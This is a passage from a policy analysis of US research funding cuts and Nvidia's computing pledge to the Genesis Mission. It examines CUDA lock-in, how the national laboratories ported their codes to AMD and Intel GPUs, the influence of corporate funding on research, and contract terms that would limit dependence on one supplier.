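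Of those who answered, 54% said they had been affected by budget cuts, 48% by cuts to the federal workforce and 47% by funding freezes. Larger shares reported uncertainty about the future (78%) and more stress and anxiety (75%). Respondents described funding decisions delayed by several months, lost jobs, cancelled training programmes and interrupted long-term monitoring.

The percentages probably don't hold for scientists in general, or even for ecologists. The societies sent the survey to more than 36,000 addresses and received 1,206 responses. The analysts kept 977 after removing suspected bots, duplicates and people who had answered less than 30% of the questions. That is under 3% of the addresses, although the true response rate is somewhat higher because some people belong to several societies. Scientists who had lost a grant had more reason to reply than others. The cuts also seem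 to have affected climate and biodiversity research more than most subjects, so a survey of computer scientists might produce very different results.

In the survey, several hundred scientists report such losses, mostly of people, time and continuity. An ecologist who has counted the same bird population for 30 years and misses two seasons has a permanent gap in her data. A student whose doctoral offer is withdrawn may leave science. Doubling Nvidia's pledge would not necessarily have helped either of them.

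### The case for more from less

The administration replies that money is the wrong measure, and that the reforms Kratsios proposed in July, together with private investment, could produce more science from a smaller federal budget. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured gives this argument some support, as does the size of corporate research.

To maintain their research output under the requested 2027 budget, NIH and the Office of Science would each have to produce about 15% more per dollar than they do now, which is ambitious but imaginable. NASA science would have to produce nearly 90% more per dollar, and NSF about 120% more.

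Kratsios says paperwork takes up nearly half of researchers' working hours. Abolishing all of it would at most double their time for research, and even if output doubled too, that wouldn't make up for a 55% cut. Realistic reforms would save far less time. Reducing paperwork would do little to offset cuts at NASA, because a spacecraft that the agency has switched off sends back no data.

There is also little evidence yet that the administration's changes have made research more efficient, and some have probably made it less efficient. Respondents to the ecologists' survey, who are not neutral, reported slower decisions and waste from projects that agencies cancelled halfway through.

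Private investment can make up for federal cuts only if companies pay for the kinds of research that the government stops funding. Kratsios himself accepts that they won't always do so. The October pledges are the most direct test so far, and they consist largely of computing and AI tools. A supporter could reasonably answer that they were never meant to replace grants. That is a good defence of Nvidia, but a supporter who makes it can no longer claim that such pledges offset the cuts.

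### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They may get to settle the 2027 budget as well as the next one. Agencies have been running since October on a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). On 8 December, House appropriators introduced another stopgap (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). If it passes, the outgoing Congress could leave the final 2027 budget to its successor. Stopgaps generally hold agencies near the previous year's funding level, which in this case protects them from the requested cuts.

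The new majorities will probably support research budgets at least as much as Senate Republicans have. House Democrats criticised their colleagues' proposed cuts to NSF and NASA in the spring, and from January they will write the House's bills. But Trump can veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

The larger change may be in whether agencies spend what they receive. Congress can write conditions into spending laws, such as deadlines for awarding grants or limits on moving money between programmes. Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* reports that the September stopgap already paused the rule that would give appointees control of grants. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* argues that without stronger protections the administration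 can keep delaying and redirecting research money. The group campaigns against the administration's policies, but NIH's slow start to 2026, despite a full budget, supports its point.

Democrats will also chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas. The members who wrote the report on NASA could demand the agency's internal instructions. They could ask DOE which programmes paid for the Genesis Mission, and request the annual report that Wright must send the president. An independent check would be useful, since Trump has dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF.

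None of this would necessarily hurt the Genesis Mission. A Democratic Congress could give Gil the money he has been asking for as new funding, rather than taking it from existing science budgets. The laboratories that receive Nvidia's computing would then still have the staff to use it.

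## Whether US research comes to depend on one supplier

Laboratories become tied to a chipmaker mainly through their software, and AI research already relies heavily on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which comes from an investment firm, tracks the chips that researchers name in open AI papers. It projects about 49,000 mentions for 2026, with 91% going to Nvidia's chips and 1% to AMD's. The count misses papers whose researchers used a cloud service without naming the chips, but Nvidia's lead over AMD is very large. The pledge could therefore deepen a dependence that already exists.

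### How dependence would build up

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. A scientist uses it to write kernels, the parts of a program that run on the GPU, and to call Nvidia's libraries for common operations such as multiplying matrices. Nvidia's compiler turns this code into instructions that only Nvidia's chips can run. To move the program to AMD's chips, she has to translate the kernels, replace the libraries and retune the program, since the two companies' chips group their calculations differently. Then she has to check that the results still agree with those from the original program. None of this produces new science, so groups tend to put it off while their CUDA code grows.

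Skills build up in a similar way. A doctoral student with free access to Nvidia's GPUs learns CUDA and leaves behind code that the next student extends. When the university buys a cluster a few years later, its researchers will reasonably ask for one that runs their software.

Suppose a group has been using 100,000 free GPU-hours a year when its credits run out. At $3 an hour, the same use would cost $300,000 a year. A rival's chips would do the work for 20% less, but moving the code would take a programmer a year and cost $150,000. The group would need two and a half years to recover that, so with a three-year grant it would probably stay with Nvidia. Nvidia could therefore charge somewhat more than its rivals and still keep the customer. A national laboratory that spent a hundred times as much on running the same code would recover the cost of moving it in about nine days.

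Khandelwal and colleagues found that few academic groups have any budget for cloud computing, so most could not pay $300,000. When the free computing ended, they would more likely stop the work or return to a few local GPUs. Nvidia's later sales would come mostly from universities and agencies buying clusters, not from individual scientists.

The effect is also weaker for the many AI researchers who never write CUDA. They use frameworks such as PyTorch, which supply the kernels and also run on AMD's GPUs and Google's chips. Researchers with custom kernels or large simulation codes have much more to translate.

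As of 2024, Nvidia's licence barred users from reverse-engineering compiled CUDA programs to run them on other companies' chips. Scientists could still translate their own source code, so the restriction mattered mainly for programs they had only in compiled form.

### What the laboratories went through to switch

Oak Ridge ordered Frontier, which uses AMD GPUs, in May 2019, when its main machine was the Nvidia-based Summit. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (Bauman, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the four years of work that followed. AMD's programming interface, HIP, closely resembles Nvidia's CUDA, and a tool called hipify translates CUDA code into HIP. In an early test on benchmark programs, hipify converted most of the code automatically and had trouble mainly with outdated CUDA syntax.

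Full applications needed more work, and how much depended on how their authors had written them:

| Code | Subject | How the team moved it | Speed on Frontier compared with Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuCCOR | Atomic nuclei | Converted all CUDA with hipify and added plug-ins for AMD's libraries | 6.1 times |
| LSMS | Metals and magnets | Replaced its own matrix method with AMD's library routines and rewrote other kernels in HIP | 7.5 times |
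| COAST | Links between findings in medical papers | Added a thin layer that calls either CUDA or HIP, then tuned the main kernel automatically | 7.4 times |
| GAMESS | Quantum chemistry | Converted its CUDA libraries to HIP | 5 times, for part of the code |
| Pele | Combustion | Dropped Fortran for C++ on a layer that supports several makers' chips | 4.2 times |

These figures suggest that a laboratory can stop using CUDA and still get the kind of speedup it would expect from newer hardware. They don't show that AMD makes better chips, because Frontier's GPUs are several years newer than Summit's.

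But these are favourable cases. Bauman and colleagues chose codes that had improved significantly, and about a third of the authors worked for AMD. The teams generally had early hardware and dedicated experts, which mattered for the molecular simulator LAMMPS. One of its more demanding models crashed intermittently on AMD's GPUs, and small changes to the code or the timing of a run could trigger the fault in a different place. The team eventually traced the problem to AMD's compiler and worked closely with AMD's compiler specialists to fix it. A university group with one programmer could easily have given up.

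Nobody seems to have published the total cost of the move. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites a figure of $11 million per 100,000 lines of code when discussing moves between GPU systems. The figure comes from *Preparing for the Future* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2022), which gives it as scientists' estimate for extensive rewriting, with FPGAs as the example. FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures, differ from a GPU far more than AMD's GPUs differ from Nvidia's. Oak Ridge's older estimate of one to three person-years per code is probably a better guide, though even that was for the harder move from CPUs to GPUs.

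Less has been published about moving to Intel's GPUs, which Argonne's Aurora uses. *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023) describes a cosmology code that its developers moved from CUDA to SYCL, an open standard that works on several makers' chips. The Pele team and the developers of a DOE climate model each wrote a single version of their code for Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs. This takes more work at first but makes the next change of supplier much easier. Portable code can be slower, though. At Oak Ridge, programs that used OpenMP, another open standard, generally ran more slowly than those that used HIP.

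### AI that translates the code

AI is making it easier to translate code. Shen and colleagues built a system in which AI agents translate a program, compile it, run it and choose a repair according to the type of error. They tested it on 30 small kernels, in both directions between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, using three openly available models. The output passed their automated check in 79% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 35% to 66% for an earlier system. *Kaizen* (2026) reports 79% for the best of a group of models trained specifically to translate from CUDA to OpenMP.

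A kernel is much smaller than a full application with hundreds of files. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which existing systems mostly failed on anything beyond trivial programs. That result is probably out of date, because AI agents became much better at rewriting large programs during 2026. Checking the translations may now be harder than producing them. A second, stricter review by an AI model found errors in translations that had compiled, run and passed the first check. Researchers could mistake even a small numerical error in a simulation for a discovery.

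The same progress could also tie laboratories more closely to Nvidia. Nvidia says its collaboration with DOE may include AI "co-scientists" that help write code for demanding scientific applications. Such an assistant could translate old CUDA code or write much more of it, depending on what its developers trained it to do.

### Who can already choose

The largest AI developers already buy chips from several suppliers. According to State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), by October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and nearly 19 gigawatts of other chips. Anthropic's deals came to about 1.3 gigawatts of Nvidia chips and up to 12 gigawatts of chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Many of these figures are upper limits, and much of the capacity does not exist yet, but companies would be unlikely to sign such contracts if they thought Nvidia's CUDA software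 was indispensable.

Like the national laboratory in the example above, these companies run a few programs on a huge scale, so a team of engineers to adapt them to new chips quickly pays for itself. Universities run thousands of programs on a small scale, so they gain less from adapting each one. This probably explains why Nvidia accounts for a minority of OpenAI's disclosed capacity but 91% of the mentions in papers.

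The rival pledges could make US research less likely to depend on Nvidia. AMD has promised half as much as Nvidia, and Google makes its own AI chips, though its pledge may consist partly of access to its models. A student who learned on AMD's machines would be more willing to use them later. Groq, a smaller chipmaker, was another possible alternative and signed a memorandum with DOE in December 2025, but Air Street Press reports that Nvidia acquired it the same month.

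A laboratory that downloads one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models can keep it and run it on its own machines, so it doesn't rely on a company continuing to offer a service. The laboratory could in principle run the model on another maker's chips, though Nvidia promotes it for use on Nvidia chips.

### What company resources do to research

Dependence matters less if scientists would have asked the same questions without donated GPUs. No study seems to have tested this, so the evidence comes from other kinds of company support.

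*Cutting the Innovation Engine* by Babina, He and colleagues (2023) is the strongest causal study of what happens when private money partly replaces federal money. It used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. The study compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40% with researchers who had not had such a cut. Affected researchers published about 15% less, and the loss was concentrated in basic and highly cited work. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any.

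Some of the private funders also ended up owning the results. When a company received a patent from these universities, it had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Company grants often come with contracts that assign such rights, but a gift of GPU time may not. The study is still a warning about combining company support with federal cuts. It also describes a precedent for the critics' fear that officials will use company money to justify cuts. In 2004 the government cut the Defense Department research agency's funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, citing rising corporate support as one reason.

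Companies can influence a field by choosing whom to support, without changing any scientist's mind. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could learn of a tie from only 20% of the papers. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years. Ties were common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit the companies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that funding caused it.

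Nvidia has less reason than a social media company to fear particular findings. Its influence would more likely favour methods that need a lot of GPUs. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) gives some support for this worry. It found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that companies concentrated on hardware and scaling up deep learning, and did less work on health and ethics. The 2026 *Nature* study found a similar narrowing in the natural sciences among papers that used AI, though it did not trace this to company support. Allen and Taufer add that academics have often responded to a shortage of computing with creative ideas that others later scaled up. Free GPUs would reduce the pressure to find such ideas.

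*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 AI conference papers. Companies had funded roughly 10% of those from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers were also slightly more likely to cite one another. The citation gap may exist because companies picked the best projects. The data also end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

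*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry and argues that company funding distorts research whatever the funder intends. It notes that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only because lawsuits exposed their documents. No comparable record exists for Nvidia. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of language research, offers a fairer test by asking whether scientists would have studied different questions without the company's resources. Nvidia or DOE could get close to an answer by recording what applicants plan to study before they know whether they will receive GPUs, then comparing those plans with what they publish.

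### Who allocates the computing and who owns the results

TechWerx, not Nvidia, runs the Genesis Mission Consortium for the Department of Energy. TechWerx is an intermediary operated by the non-profit institute RTI International. According to MeriTalk, the consortium's tasks include lining up partners and resources, promoting funding calls, arranging agreements and tracking projects. Members such as Nvidia can help develop standards through its working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics.

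DOE does not seem to have published a rule for dividing the donated computing. It is unclear who ranks competing requests, whether a donor can refuse a project, and whether a scientist can ask for AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's. The NAIRR pilot, by contrast, has a published review process.

The rules on ownership are clearer for teams that win Department of Energy (DOE) awards. DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) are templates for a flexible type of federal contract. Under them, partners divide their rights in a separate project agreement, which the team must sign within 30 days of the award taking effect. That agreement covers datasets, code and trained models, including their weights. The team must show it to DOE but can black out commercially sensitive parts, so the public may never learn what a company received. Under one of the templates, a team can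 mark much of its prepared data as protected, though not research data it publishes.

Thirty days is a short time for a university to negotiate with a company that has far more lawyers. DOE offers model agreements for work with its laboratories, which should help. Any cost share that DOE requires from a team can be in kind and come from a project partner, so donated GPU time could apparently count. That would give applicants another reason to join with a company that can provide it.

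None of this governs computing that Nvidia gives to a university outside a DOE award. The two sides can agree on their own terms.

### Nvidia's other business before the government

Nvidia supplies chips for federal supercomputers, contributes to a federal research programme and needs federal permission to sell its most advanced chips in China. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in exchange for export licences. On 8 December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. DOE announced its memorandum with Nvidia ten days later.

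The August deal openly exchanged money for licences. Nothing published seems to link any export decision to the Genesis Mission or to the $1 billion, and the memorandum was one of 24, many of them with organisations that don't export chips. However, DOE benefits from Nvidia's pledge and can also advise on Nvidia's exports. The Commerce Department issues export licences, but a 1995 executive order gives DOE and the State and Defense departments the right to review applications.

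The conflict-of-interest rules in DOE's award templates are not designed to address dependence on one supplier. They require an award winner to have a policy that covers its senior staff and the organisation as a whole, tell DOE about any actual or potential conflict, and agree on a plan to deal with it. A university might have to report, for example, that a professor advising on the platform's hardware also received free computing from Nvidia. But these duties apply to the award winner, which is usually a university or laboratory and not its company partner, and only to work under the award.

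Other federal rules cover parts of the problem. Officials may not take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but a gift to a programme gives no official a personal stake. Procurement rules have long limited companies' ability to bid on a purchase after helping to write its requirements. Those limits could matter because Nvidia has offered to integrate the Genesis Mission's platform and also sells the hardware that the platform would use.

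### Terms that would limit dependence

A university that accepts Nvidia's computing could protect itself with a few terms in the contract:

- The computing lasts as long as the project, with a year's notice if Nvidia has to withdraw it. DOE's own templates let either side end an award without cause on 30 days' notice, which would be a poor model for a gift that a doctoral student depends on.
- The university keeps its data, code and trained models, and can move them to any other system.
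- Nvidia gets no exclusive rights and no promise of future purchases.
- Scientists can publish whatever they find, including tests in which a rival's chips do better, and they name the gift in every paper.
- Independent reviewers choose the projects, and Nvidia advises only on whether its machines can run them.

The NuCCOR team could switch quickly because it had long kept its physics code separate from the code for any particular chip. Funders could ask for the same separation in new programs and pay for a regular test run on a second maker's hardware. For a small code, that might take a few weeks of a programmer's time each year, and the group would find out early if changing suppliers was becoming difficult.

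DOE could do more than any single university because the consortium has pledges from Nvidia, AMD and Google. It could let applicants choose among the three companies' systems and give extra programming help to those who want to switch. Nvidia would probably still be the most popular choice, but scientists would have a practical way to try an alternative before their university orders its next cluster.
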